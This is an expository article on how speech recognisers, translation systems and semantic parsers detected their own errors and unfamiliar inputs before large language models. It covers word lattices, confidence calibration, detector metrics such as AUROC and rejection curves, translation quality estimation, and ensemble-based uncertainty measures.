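# Out-of-distribution and error detection in speech recognition, machine translation and semantic parsing before large language models

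## What are error detection and out-of-distribution detection, and how are they measured?

Error detection ranks or flags a system's outputs by how likely they are to be wrong. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that come from a different distribution than the system's training data, whether or not the output is wrong. Both tasks exist because a trained model returns an output for almost any input. Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018) noted in *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing* that parsers at the time produced an output for every request, even when it was a random guess.

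Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated the two problems together and proposed common ways to measure progress on both. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Most of their experiments used classifiers, which pick one label from a short list. Speech recognisers, translation systems and semantic parsers produce sequences, which complicates nearly every definition in the field.

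Until about 2022, researchers mostly studied these questions on models trained for a single task. Large language models have since replaced single-task models in much of this work. In semantic parsing, *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models* (2024) describes parsers built on large language models as dominant in research and applied use.

### Three tasks, and what counts as right

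A speech recogniser turns audio, such as someone reading a page of a novel aloud, into text. A translation system turns a sentence in one language into a sentence in another, for example "The meeting starts at nine" into "Die Sitzung beginnt um neun". A semantic parser turns a request into a program. Dong and colleagues used a dataset that pairs the description "for every key in sorted list of user_settings" with the line of Python `for key in sorted(user_settings):`.

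The neural versions of all three commonly work the same way. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces the output one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the input and the tokens already produced. A model of this kind is autoregressive. The probability of a whole output y for an input x is the product of the steps:

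P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

If a three-token output has step probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the sequence has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Researchers usually add the logarithms of the step probabilities instead, which gives the sequence log-probability.

There are too many possible outputs to check them all. The translation models trained in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) had a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁴⁶ different ten-token sequences. Systems therefore usually use beam search, which keeps a small number of the most probable partial outputs, extends each by one token, keeps the most probable results, and repeats until the outputs are complete. Malinin and Gales kept 5 candidates at a time for translation and 20 for speech.

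Correct output means something different in each task. In speech recognition, the standard measure is word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker said "meet me at the north gate" and the system returned "meet me at north gate eight", one word is missing and one is extra, so the rate is 2 out of 6, or 33%.

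Translation has no such clear measure of error. BLEU, the usual automatic score, measures how much the words and short phrases of a translation overlap with those of a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. Malinin and Gales call it only a proxy for quality. A high score indicates a good translation, but a good translation can also score low if its wording differs from the reference. Human judges assess quality better, but they are more expensive.

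The strictest test for programs is exact match, which *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) defines as an exact string match with the reference. The alternative is to execute both programs and compare the results. This allows harmless differences in the code, but it also counts a wrong program as correct if it happens to return the right answer.

### Wrong, unfamiliar or overconfident

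Error detection and OOD detection are separate problems. An unfamiliar input often produces a wrong output, but a system can also handle an unfamiliar input correctly or make a mistake on a familiar one. The table shows all four combinations for an imaginary air-travel assistant. The seat request comes from *Identifying Domain Adjacent Instances for Semantic Parsers* (Ferguson, Christensen and colleagues, 2018), and the ambiguous hour comes from Dong and colleagues.

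| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | "Cancel my flight to SFO" becomes a cancellation | "The flight is at 9 o'clock" becomes 9 am, but the traveller meant 9 pm |
| **Unfamiliar input** | "Scrap the SFO trip", worded unlike anything in training, still becomes a cancellation | "Change my seat to 23A" becomes a change of flight |

An error detector should flag the right-hand column, and an OOD detector should flag the bottom row. So a perfect error detector and a perfect OOD detector give opposite results on the ambiguous hour and the scrapped trip.

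A model can be right on most unfamiliar inputs. Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and tested it on reviews of businesses. It got 94.4% of them right, compared with 93.8% of film reviews like those in its training data. An OOD detector that perfectly separated the business reviews from the film reviews would not have helped find the classifier's mistakes. In the same experiments, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another did much worse on unfamiliar inputs, with accuracy falling from 90.1% to 67.5% when the sentences came from a different collection.

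Calibration is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 of them right. A system can be calibrated and still be useless for error detection. If it is right 70% of the time and gives every output a confidence of 0.7, it is calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell right outputs from wrong ones. A system can also rank its outputs perfectly and be poorly calibrated. If it gives 0.99 to all its right outputs and 0.95 to all its wrong ones, its confidence separates the two groups but greatly overstates its reliability.

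Hendrycks and Gimpel found something close to that second case. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91%. That is far too high for images that contain no digit, but real digits tended to score higher still. In about 90% of pairs of one real digit and one noise image, the classifier was more confident about the real digit.

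### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system is trained on and the data it receives in use, and researchers have tested quite different kinds of shift under that name.

The mildest distribution shift is a change of topic or style. Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, trained a German–English system on news commentary and tested it on the proceedings of the European Parliament. But a change that seems mild to a human can be severe for a machine. A speech recogniser that Malinin and Gales trained on audiobooks had a word error rate of 5.6% on clean recordings of books and about 79% on recordings of meetings.

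Background noise degrades the audio without changing the words. Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed speech recordings with the sounds of airports, restaurants and trains, quietly enough that a listener could still hear the speaker clearly. Their recogniser's output then needed more than twice as many corrections. A larger shift is to use input in another language. Examples are Chinese speech given to a recogniser trained on English and, in an experiment by Xiao and colleagues, Dutch sentences given to a system that translates from German. Dutch is a good test because it shares much of its vocabulary with German, so the input looks plausible to anyone who speaks neither language.

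Semantic parsers have a particular problem with requests outside the system's scope. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish requests that are out-of-domain from those that are only "domain-adjacent". Asking an air-travel assistant to transfer $200 is out-of-domain, and can be recognized by its vocabulary. Asking it to change a seat is domain-adjacent because the topic and wording fit, but the parser's output language cannot represent seats. Any program the parser produces for that request must be wrong, and a system that runs it may change the traveller's flight.

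Compositional shift is subtler because every part of the input is familiar. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Oren, Herzig and colleagues, 2020) describes testing whether a model generalises to new structures built from components it saw in training. *Finding needles in a haystack* (2021) gives the example of an assistant trained on "Show me Thai restaurants that allow pets" and "How many hotels are there in Tokyo", which may fail on "How many hotels in Tokyo allow pets?"

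Arora and colleagues divide the features of a text into semantic features, which are relevant to the correct label, and background features, which are not. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because "movie" gives way to "book" while "best" and "beautifully" still indicate praise. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift, because the correct class was absent from the system's training data.

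The distinction between background shift and semantic shift predicts which detector will work better. Arora and colleagues compared a classifier's confidence with the probability assigned to the input by a separate language model trained on the familiar texts. When the task was to tell business reviews from film reviews, a background shift, the language model separated the two sets almost perfectly (98.7%, where 50% is guessing), while the classifier's confidence barely beat chance (57.5%). For news stories on subjects absent from training, a semantic shift, the classifier's confidence scored 78.9% and the language model 60.2%. A classifier learns to ignore whatever does not affect the label, so its confidence is unlikely to fall much when only the background changes.

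This work concerned classifiers, and its division between background and semantic shifts fits sequence tasks less well. Noise and changes of style resemble background shifts, and out-of-scope requests resemble semantic shifts. Compositional shift doesn't fit neatly into either category, because each feature is familiar and only the arrangement is new.

### Where the scores come from

Every detector uses a score for each input or output. The score that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, which Hendrycks and Gimpel use as a baseline. Another option is to train a second model, called a confidence model, on outputs labelled right or wrong to predict whether a new output is correct. Malinin and Gales object that these labels are noisy and that a shift in the data can cause errors in the second model as easily as in the first.

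Ensembles avoid the labels. An ensemble is several models trained for the same task from different random starting points, whose predictions one averages and compares. On inputs like the training data the models tend to agree, because training pushed them all towards the same answers. On unfamiliar inputs nothing did, so they may scatter. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed using ordinary ensembles this way, after years in which people had built them mainly for accuracy. Disagreement between the models estimates knowledge uncertainty, the part that comes from what a model has not learned. It differs from data uncertainty, which belongs to the task: more training would not settle whether "9 o'clock" means morning or evening. (Authors vary in their labels. Dong and colleagues call the clock example "input uncertainty" and keep "data uncertainty"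 for poor coverage by the training set.)

Ensembles take a lot of computation. Malinin and Gales used ten translation models and six speech models, and report a training time of eight days on eight graphics processors for the speech models. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching on after training. Dong and colleagues ran their parser's network repeatedly with different units switched off and computed the variance of the probabilities it gave to the program the parser had originally produced. A low variance, as with 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80, suggests a stable answer, while a high variance, as with 0.90, 0.20 and 0.60, suggests an unstable one.

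### Measuring a detector

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate.

The most common alternative is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases caught against the share of negative cases flagged by mistake, for every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a detector gives two unfamiliar inputs (the positive cases) scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and three familiar inputs scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.5 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the detector tends to rate unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than the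 familiar ones.

AUROC does not account for how rare positive cases are, so it can make a detector look better than it is. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does account for this. It is based on precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that are flagged). In the example, catching both unfamiliar inputs means flagging three inputs, for a precision of 2 in 3. If each familiar score occurred ten times, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but catching both unfamiliar inputs would mean flagging twelve, and precision would drop to 1 in 6. The AUPR, computed as average precision, would fall from 0.83 to 0.58. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of positive cases, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that share. When Hendrycks and Gimpel looked for the mistakes of their digit classifier, which erred on 1.7% of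 images, their detector had an AUROC of 97% and an AUPR of 48%.

Deploying a detector also requires choosing a threshold. The false positive rate at 90% detection is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 90% of unfamiliar ones. Many papers use 95% instead, as Arora and colleagues do. The choice of positive class can also differ. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar images as the positive class, so a false positive is an unfamiliar image that the detector fails to flag. Figures from different papers can be compared only after checking which class each paper treats as positive.

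Rejection curves suit error detection better, because they show how much error a detector would help remove. The detector ranks the outputs from most to least uncertain, a human corrects them in that order, and the curve shows the error that remains as more outputs are corrected. A random ranking gives, on average, a straight line down to zero. An ideal ranking puts the worst outputs first, so its curve drops steeply. Malinin and Gales define the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) as the area between the detector's curve and the straight line, divided by the area between the ideal curve and the straight line.

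Suppose a detector ranks five transcripts, two of them wrong, and puts the wrong ones first and third. As a person corrects the transcripts in that order, the error rate falls from 40% to 20, 20, 0, 0 and 0%. The ideal order would give 20, 0, 0, 0 and 0%, and a random order would average 32, 24, 16, 8 and 0%. The detector's gains over random add up to 40 points and the ideal gains to 60, so the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is 67%. The same ranking has an AUROC of 0.83. When outputs are simply right or wrong, PRR is AUROC rescaled so that guessing scores zero (2 × 0.83 − 1 = 0.67). Unlike AUROC, PRR also works for graded errors such as word error rate. Xiao and colleagues used a similar measure, the performance-retention curve, in which uncertain outputs are deleted instead of corrected.

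Calibration has its own measure, expected calibration error. Guo and colleagues compute it by sorting predictions into bins by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (size of bin ÷ number of predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 45 of those are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. If the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right, the gap is zero. Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A common way to reduce this error is temperature scaling, which rescales a model's raw scores by one number fitted on held-out data. This changes the model's confidence but not its predictions, so, as *Revisiting the Calibration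 of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, classification accuracy stays the same.

### Why a sequence is harder to judge than a label

It is easy to measure how concentrated a classifier's probabilities are when it has only ten labels. But a translation model assigns probability to more sentences than a computer could list, so even a basic quantity such as the entropy of its predictions has to be approximated.

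A low probability also doesn't always mean that an output is wrong. "Die Sitzung beginnt um neun" and "Das Treffen fängt um neun an" are both good translations of the same sentence, so even a perfectly trained model divides probability between them, and each gets a lower score. This problem mostly doesn't arise in speech recognition, because a recording has one correct transcript. Longer outputs also tend to have lower probabilities. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.95, a 20-token output has a probability of 0.36 and a 40-token output has a probability of 0.13. Many scores therefore divide the log-probability by the number of tokens.

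Most wrong sequences are only partly wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested OOD detection on their speech recogniser but skipped error detection because its errors were not binary and lay along a range of edit distances. Judging each token separately works tolerably for transcripts. For translation, Malinin and Gales considered token labels ill-posed and left them out, since a legitimate change of word order can mark every correct word as an error. They scored whole sentences by BLEU, but few translations came near 100 and the shortfall was spread across many sentences, so even an ideal ranking gained little over a random one.

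## How did speech and translation systems rate their own output before neural sequence models?

The speech recognisers and translation systems of the 1990s and 2000s combined several separately trained statistical models and searched for the word sequence with the best combined score. A recogniser used an acoustic model to score how well the sounds fitted each word and a language model to score how plausibly the words followed one another. Ueffing and Ney (2007), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, describe the same division in translation, where one model linked the output to the source sentence and another favoured well-formed output.

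The search used the combined score only to find the highest-scoring candidate, so the scores did not have to add up to one and could not be read as confidences. Turning a score into a probability meant dividing it by the total score of all the candidates. These candidates usually came from a word lattice, a by-product of the search.

### Word lattices and confusion networks

A word lattice is a graph of the most promising outputs. Each edge carries a word and a score, and every path from start to end spells out one possible transcript. Paths share edges, so a small lattice can hold a very large number of transcripts. Suppose a lattice has only three paths:

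- "meet me at the north gate", with probability 0.5
- "meet me at north gate eight", with probability 0.3
- "meet me at the north gates", with probability 0.2

A word's posterior is the total probability of the paths through it. "The" lies on the first and third paths, so its posterior is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. "North" lies on all three and gets 1.0, while "eight" gets 0.3. A word can therefore have a high posterior even when no single transcript has a high probability.

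Real lattices have too many paths to list, so systems used the forward–backward algorithm. For each edge, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all paths from the start to the edge, and separately those of all paths from the edge to the end. It then multiplies the two sums by the edge's own probability and divides by the total probability of all paths through the lattice.

A confusion network simplifies the lattice into a row of slots, each with competing words and their posteriors. In the example, one slot holds "the" (0.7) or nothing (0.3), another holds "gate" (0.8) or "gates" (0.2), and the last holds nothing (0.7) or "eight" (0.3). Taking the most probable entry in each slot gives a transcript, which may differ from the most probable path. If the three paths had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the second and third shared a word that the first lacked, that word would be chosen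 with a posterior of 0.6, even though the first path is the most probable. Searching for the best path maximises the chance that the whole transcript is right, while choosing slot by slot is meant to reduce the number of wrong words, which word error rate measures.

Evermann and Woodland (2000) used confusion networks in Cambridge University's system for the March 2000 Hub5 evaluation, an official test on telephone conversations. They report that transcripts taken from the networks were significantly more accurate than the recogniser's ordinary output. The networks' posteriors also served as confidence scores.

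### Correcting scores that were too high

The search discards unlikely paths to save time, so the lattice contains only some of the possible paths, and the discarded paths' share of the probability goes to the rest. If the search had discarded the second path in the example, the posterior of "the" would have risen from 0.7 to (0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 0.7 = 1.0. A lattice with fewer paths therefore makes the recogniser appear more certain, even though the audio is the same.

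The remedy was to train a mapping from posteriors to confidence scores on speech with known transcripts. In a second paper, Evermann and Woodland (2000) suggested using decision trees as the mapping. A simple tree would split the posteriors into ranges and replace each one with the share of training words in its range that were right. If only 80% of the words with posteriors above 0.95 were right, a new word in that range would get a confidence of 0.8. They tested their methods on broadcast news and telephone conversations, and improved both word error rate and normalised cross-entropy.

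Normalised cross-entropy was the measure of confidence in the official evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It compares a system's confidence scores with the least informative honest alternative, which is to give every word the same confidence, equal to the overall share of right words:

NCE = (H_base − H_conf) ÷ H_base

H_conf adds up −log₂(c) for every right word and −log₂(1 − c) for every wrong word, where c is the word's confidence. H_base is the same sum with the constant confidence in place of c for every word. A perfect system scores 1, the constant scores 0, and a system whose confidence is worse than the constant scores below 0.

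The measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. The earlier example system ranks its outputs perfectly, giving 0.99 to the right ones and 0.95 to the wrong ones. If it gets eight words out of ten right, H_base is 7.22 and H_conf is 8.76, so the normalised cross-entropy is −0.21. A trained mapping that turned 0.95 into 0.05 would raise the normalised cross-entropy to 0.96 without changing the order of the words. A gain can therefore come from better calibration alone, so it does not show that a system has become better at finding its errors.

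Ajorloo, in *Speech Recognition Results Confidence Measures*, divides research on confidence measures into three approaches: posteriors, combinations of several features that predict errors, and utterance verification, which treats the recogniser's answer as a hypothesis to accept or reject. Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues (1997) took the second approach in *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*. They trained a small neural network to combine different sources of knowledge into one confidence score for each word, and illustrated it on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations.

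In *Calibration of Confidence Measures In Speech Recognition*, Yu, Li and Deng considered users who could not modify the recogniser. They calibrated its confidence scores in a separate step after recognition and developed three methods for doing so, two of which were neural networks. Researchers later trained confidence models for neural recognisers on the same principle.

Scores accumulate with every moment of audio, so long stretches of speech caused the same difficulty that long outputs cause for neural models. *Confidence Measures Derived from an Acceptor HMM*, which tested utterance verification on read business news and broadcast programmes, cites an earlier comparison in which dividing by duration improved every confidence measure. The evaluation metrics in that comparison also broadly agreed on which measures were better.

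### Words and requests the system did not know

Speech recognisers of this period could output only words in their vocabulary. If a caller said "Reykjavik" and the vocabulary lacked it, the recogniser would return the closest-sounding words it had, perhaps "wreck your wick". Detecting out-of-vocabulary words was an early form of out-of-distribution detection. It was an unusually clear case because the output for such a word had to be wrong, so a perfect detector would also have found every error of this kind.

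One method of detecting unknown words in speech added a filler to the recognizer's vocabulary. A filler is a generic model that accepts any sequence of speech sounds, or of sub-word units such as syllables, but has a penalty applied to its score. A real word that fits the audio well still scores higher than the filler. If no word in the vocabulary fits, the filler scores highest despite the penalty, and the system marks that stretch of audio as an unknown word. A low penalty catches more unknown words but also replaces more known ones, so setting it amounts to choosing a detection threshold.

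Another method ran two recognisers on the same audio. The first had to choose words from the list, while the second transcribed individual speech sounds (phones) freely. For a known word, the two should roughly agree. For "Reykjavik", the freely transcribed phones would fit the audio much better than the pronunciation of "wreck your wick", and a large gap between the two scores suggested an unknown word. Noise complicates this comparison because it can lower a word's score even when the recogniser has chosen correctly.

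*Use Of Acoustic Prior Information For Confidence Measure In Asr* (2005) tested a confidence measure on out-of-vocabulary words and on errors caused by added noise. The measure accounted for how well the acoustic model performed on each speech sound. The reasoning is that a poor match is stronger evidence of a problem for a sound the model usually recognises than for one it often gets wrong.

Semantic parsers built on a grammar could reject a request without computing a confidence score. Such a parser applies rules that connect words and phrases to pieces of a program, and it returns no parse if no combination of rules covers the request. An air-travel grammar with no rule for seats would reject "Change my seat to 23A". It would also reject "Scrap the SFO trip" if its vocabulary lacked the word "scrap". It would accept "The flight is at 9 o'clock" but might confuse a.m. and p.m. Rejection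 therefore detected gaps in the grammar's coverage, including harmless ones like a missing synonym, but not misinterpretations of requests the grammar covered.

Neural sequence models lacked both safeguards. A recogniser that builds words from pieces can spell names that were not in its training data, which avoids many of the errors that a fixed vocabulary forces, but it has no fixed vocabulary that a word can fall outside. Neural parsers returned a program for every request.

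### When is a translated word wrong?

Researchers applied confidence estimation to speech recognition before translation. Ueffing and Ney credit the first work on confidence estimation for statistical translation to Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*. Gandrabur and Foster applied it to a tool that proposed the next few words as a human translator typed. They trained neural networks to estimate the probability that a proposal was correct, using the translation model's own probabilities and features of the context.

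Word order makes lattice posteriors harder to apply to translation than to speech recognition. In speech, competing words occupy the same stretch of audio. Candidate translations have no shared timing, and the same word can appear in different positions. For example, "meeting" is the second word of "The meeting starts at nine" and the fourth word of "At nine the meeting starts". If the posterior for "meeting" counts only candidates with the word in second position, the second translation lowers that posterior even though it also contains the word.

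Ueffing and Ney therefore compared several definitions of what it means for a word to occur in another candidate. The strictest required the word to be in the same position. A looser one allowed it to be up to three positions away. Another required the word to be matched to itself when the two sentences were aligned with the fewest possible edits (a Levenshtein alignment). The loosest, which they called count-based, required only that the candidate contain the word often enough, in any position.

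The same question arises when labelling words right or wrong for the test. Ueffing and Ney used two rules that compare the output with a human reference translation. The first, based on word error rate, counts a word as right if the alignment pairs it with the same word in the reference. The second, based on position-independent error rate, counts a word as right if it appears anywhere in the reference. If the reference is "The meeting starts at nine" and the output is "At nine the meeting starts", the first rule marks "at" and "nine" wrong, while the second marks every word right. The second rule is too lenient in other cases. If the reference is "The dog bit the man", it marks every word of "The man bit the dog" right. Both rules mark "begins" wrong where the reference has "starts".

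The rule for judging whether a word is right considerably changes the apparent quality of the system. Ueffing and Ney had two reference translations for speeches from the European Parliament. Under the alignment rule, 69.8% of the output words were right when they used only the closer reference, compared with 81.5% under the position-free rule when they accepted words from either reference.

They tested the measures on English translations of French manuals for Xerox machines, the Spanish parliamentary speeches and Chinese news. For each measure, they chose a threshold on separate data and used it to tag every word as right or wrong. The table gives the percentage of words tagged incorrectly, with the AUROC in brackets, also in per cent. Both use the alignment rule. The baseline tags every word as right.

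| Confidence measure | Xerox manuals | Parliament | Chinese news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.2 | 30.2 | 46.2 |
| Posterior with alignment | 31.3 (72.6) | 25.7 (75.4) | 37.2 (67.4) |
| Phrase dictionary | 30.6 (74.4) | 26.8 (67.5) | 37.3 (66.7) |
| Single-word dictionary | 39.2 (67.0) | 27.7 (68.7) | 42.9 (58.0) |

The two dictionary measures score each output word by its probability as a translation of words or phrases in the source, using statistics from the training data rather than the system's list of candidates. The best measure depended on the kind of text. The phrase dictionary gave the best result on the manuals, which had a narrow and repetitive vocabulary, but fell well behind the posterior on the parliamentary speeches. Ueffing and Ney attribute this to the speeches' almost unrestricted subject matter, which the phrase statistics covered less well.

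Even the best of these detectors performed modestly. On the parliamentary speeches, the posterior reduced the share of wrong tags by only 4.5 percentage points, leaving about a quarter of the words with the wrong tag. Combining three measures raised the AUROC by at most 4.4 points and lowered it in one case.

The ranking of the measures also depended on how errors were labelled. On the parliamentary speeches, the alignment posterior beat the count-based measure under the alignment rule (75.4% against 71.4%) but lost to it under the position-free rule (74.2% against 78.3%). Each measure scored higher when the labels used its own definition of an error. Comparisons of detectors therefore partly reflect how closely each detector's definition of an error matches the one used in the test.

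Because the dictionary measures need only the source and the output, Ueffing and Ney could also apply them to Systran, a non-statistical system available through a public website. On Spanish manuals, the phrase dictionary reduced the wrong tags from 43.7% to 17.3%. Its AUROC was 87.5%, compared with 77.0% on their own statistical system's output for the same manuals. Systran's errors were probably easier to detect because the dictionary came from similar manuals and contained specialised terms that Systran lacked.

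The posteriors were also difficult to calibrate because they depended on the overall scale of the weights that the translation system gave its component models. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changed the posteriors but not the best translation. For example, doubling the weights squares the candidates' scores, which are then rescaled to sum to 1. Three candidates at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the posterior of a word that appears in the first and third rises from 0.70 to 0.76. Ueffing and Ney therefore tuned the overall scale for confidence as a separate step. They also tuned the relative weights again for the phrase dictionary, because the weights that produced the best translations were not necessarily the best for finding errors.

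Word confidences could also improve the translations. Ueffing and Ney multiplied the confidences of the words in each candidate sentence and used the product as an additional score for choosing among thousands of candidates. This raised BLEU on the parliamentary speeches from 45.5 to 46.5. The gain was smaller, from 46.6 to 47.2, when the system already used three other models to re-rank its candidates.

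### From confidence to quality estimation

Many uses of translation need a judgement on a whole sentence, such as when a professional translator decides whether to edit a machine translation or start again. In *Confidence estimation for machine translation*, Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004) estimated confidence for both words and sentences, using data from NIST's 2003 Chinese–English evaluation. Their work, which came out of a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University, established the pattern of computing many features of each translation and training a classifier on them.

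*Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems* (Specia, Cancedda and colleagues, 2009) describes the sentence-level experiments of Blatz and colleagues, who computed 91 features and trained neural networks and naive Bayes, a simpler probabilistic classifier. For labels, they scored each translation automatically against references, by word error rate or by the NIST score (a relative of BLEU), and counted the top 5% or 30% as correct. No single feature proved significantly more useful than the others, which suggested to Specia and colleagues that many were redundant. At word level, however, Ueffing and Ney report that word posteriors were the best single features in Blatz and colleagues' study.

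Labelling sentences by a cut-off at 5% or 30% takes little effort, but it does not define a correct translation. Sentences just above and just below the cut-off are almost equally good, and the cut-off moves with the quality of the whole collection. Human labels were one alternative. Ueffing and Ney describe a 2004 experiment in which Quirk trained better predictors on 350 hand-labelled sentences than on a much larger set labelled automatically. Specia and colleagues also describe the experiment, but caution that the 350 sentences came from one system and one language pair, so the result may not generalise.

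Specia and colleagues used regression to predict a continuous score instead of classifying translations as good or bad. Of their 84 features, 54 were glass-box features, which could use information from inside the translation system, such as its model scores, its alternative translations for each word and the number of candidates its search had abandoned. The other 30 were black-box features, which needed only the source, the translation and collections of text. They included sentence lengths, mismatched punctuation, and how often the source's word sequences appeared in a reference collection. This last feature measures how familiar the input is, so error prediction already relied partly on a simple form of OOD detection.

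The human scores measured quality in several ways. Judges rated some translations from 1 to 5 for adequacy. Professional translators rated 4,000 English–Spanish sentences from 1 (translate again from scratch) to 4 (fit for purpose). For 3,000 English–Russian sentences about the car industry, the score was the time a translator took to correct the output, divided by the length of the source. Correction time measures the work that matters to a translation business, without requiring anyone to judge whether each word is right.

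The predictions were typically off by about 1.1 points on the five-point scale and by 0.6 to 0.7 on the four-point scale. Specia and colleagues note that a user might therefore see a 5 on the five-point scale for a translation that deserved a 4. These averages do not measure how well the predictor ranked good translations above bad ones.

On about 6,000 French–English sentences with automatic scores, a selected set of 32 features predicted quality better than all 84. The most reliable features included the average number of possible translations for each source word, the ratio of source length to output length, and the share of the search that the system had abandoned. They did not include the system's own overall score. Half of the most useful features were black-box, which means that much of the information about a translation's quality was available without looking inside the system.

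That finding helps to explain why researchers came to call the task quality estimation. Specia and colleagues still called it confidence estimation, but a predictor built on black-box features estimates quality from outside the translation system and does not measure the system's own confidence. Turchi (2010), in *Machine translation evaluation versus quality estimation*, found that such predictions correlated better with human judgements than the common reference-based metrics did, even when the predictor had been trained on other systems, languages and subjects. Reference-based metrics such as BLEU were known to be weak on single sentences and so were easy to beat, but the predictor beat them without using a reference translation.

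Users given a continuous score still had to decide which translations to discard. *Improving the confidence of Machine Translation quality estimates* (Turchi, 2009) set the threshold according to the level of confidence a task required, and reported better estimates than classification or regression gave without this step. By 2012 there was a public competition, the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation's *Shared Task* (2012), in which entrants predicted the quality of unseen sentences without reference translations. Later systems performed the same task with neural networks instead of hand-designed features.

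## How can the uncertainty of a whole output sequence be computed?

Statistical systems can use word lattices to add up the probabilities of their candidate outputs. Autoregressive models produce no such lattice because their probability for each token depends on every earlier token, so two candidates that end in the same words cannot share a path. By 2019, researchers had begun to estimate uncertainty in neural translation with Monte Carlo dropout, but Malinin and Gales object that this work ignored the enormous number of possible outputs. Their framework, released as a preprint in 2020 and presented at ICLR in 2021, defines uncertainty for any ensemble and identifies which quantities a system can estimate during ordinary use.

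### Total uncertainty and disagreement

For example, suppose an ensemble of two models predicts a single token with two possible values. The first model gives the values probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5).

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A distribution over two equally likely values has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the highest possible for two values.

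Expected data uncertainty is the average of the models' entropies. Each model strongly favours one value, so each entropy, and therefore the average, is only 0.325 nats. Subtracting this from the total leaves 0.368 nats, the mutual information between the token and the choice of model. Knowing which model made the prediction would reduce uncertainty about the token by this amount, which is used as an estimate of knowledge uncertainty.

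Now suppose both models predict (0.5, 0.5). The averaged prediction and the total uncertainty are the same as before, but expected data uncertainty is also 0.693, so mutual information is zero. Well-trained models should behave this way on "The flight is at 9 o'clock", where each splits its probability between morning and evening.

Disagreement can also be measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two predictions:

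KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) ÷ Q(y)]

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and it is large when Q gives a low probability to something that P makes likely. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result, which is why the framework has three measures of disagreement:

- Mutual information is the average of KL(model ‖ averaged prediction).
- Expected pairwise divergence is the average of KL(model ‖ other model) over all pairs, including each model paired with itself.
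- Reverse mutual information, which Malinin and Gales introduced, is the average of KL(averaged prediction ‖ model).

In the example, the divergence between the two models is 1.758 in either direction. Each model's divergence from itself is zero, so the pairwise divergence, averaged over the four pairs, is 0.879. Reverse mutual information is this average minus mutual information, or 0.879 − 0.368 = 0.511.

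| Measure, in nats | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected data uncertainty | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Mutual information | 0.368 | 0 |
| Expected pairwise divergence | 0.879 | 0 |
| Reverse mutual information | 0.511 | 0 |

Later work kept these definitions. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) proves that the pairwise divergence is the sum of the other two measures. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) uses the same family of comparisons between single models and their average.

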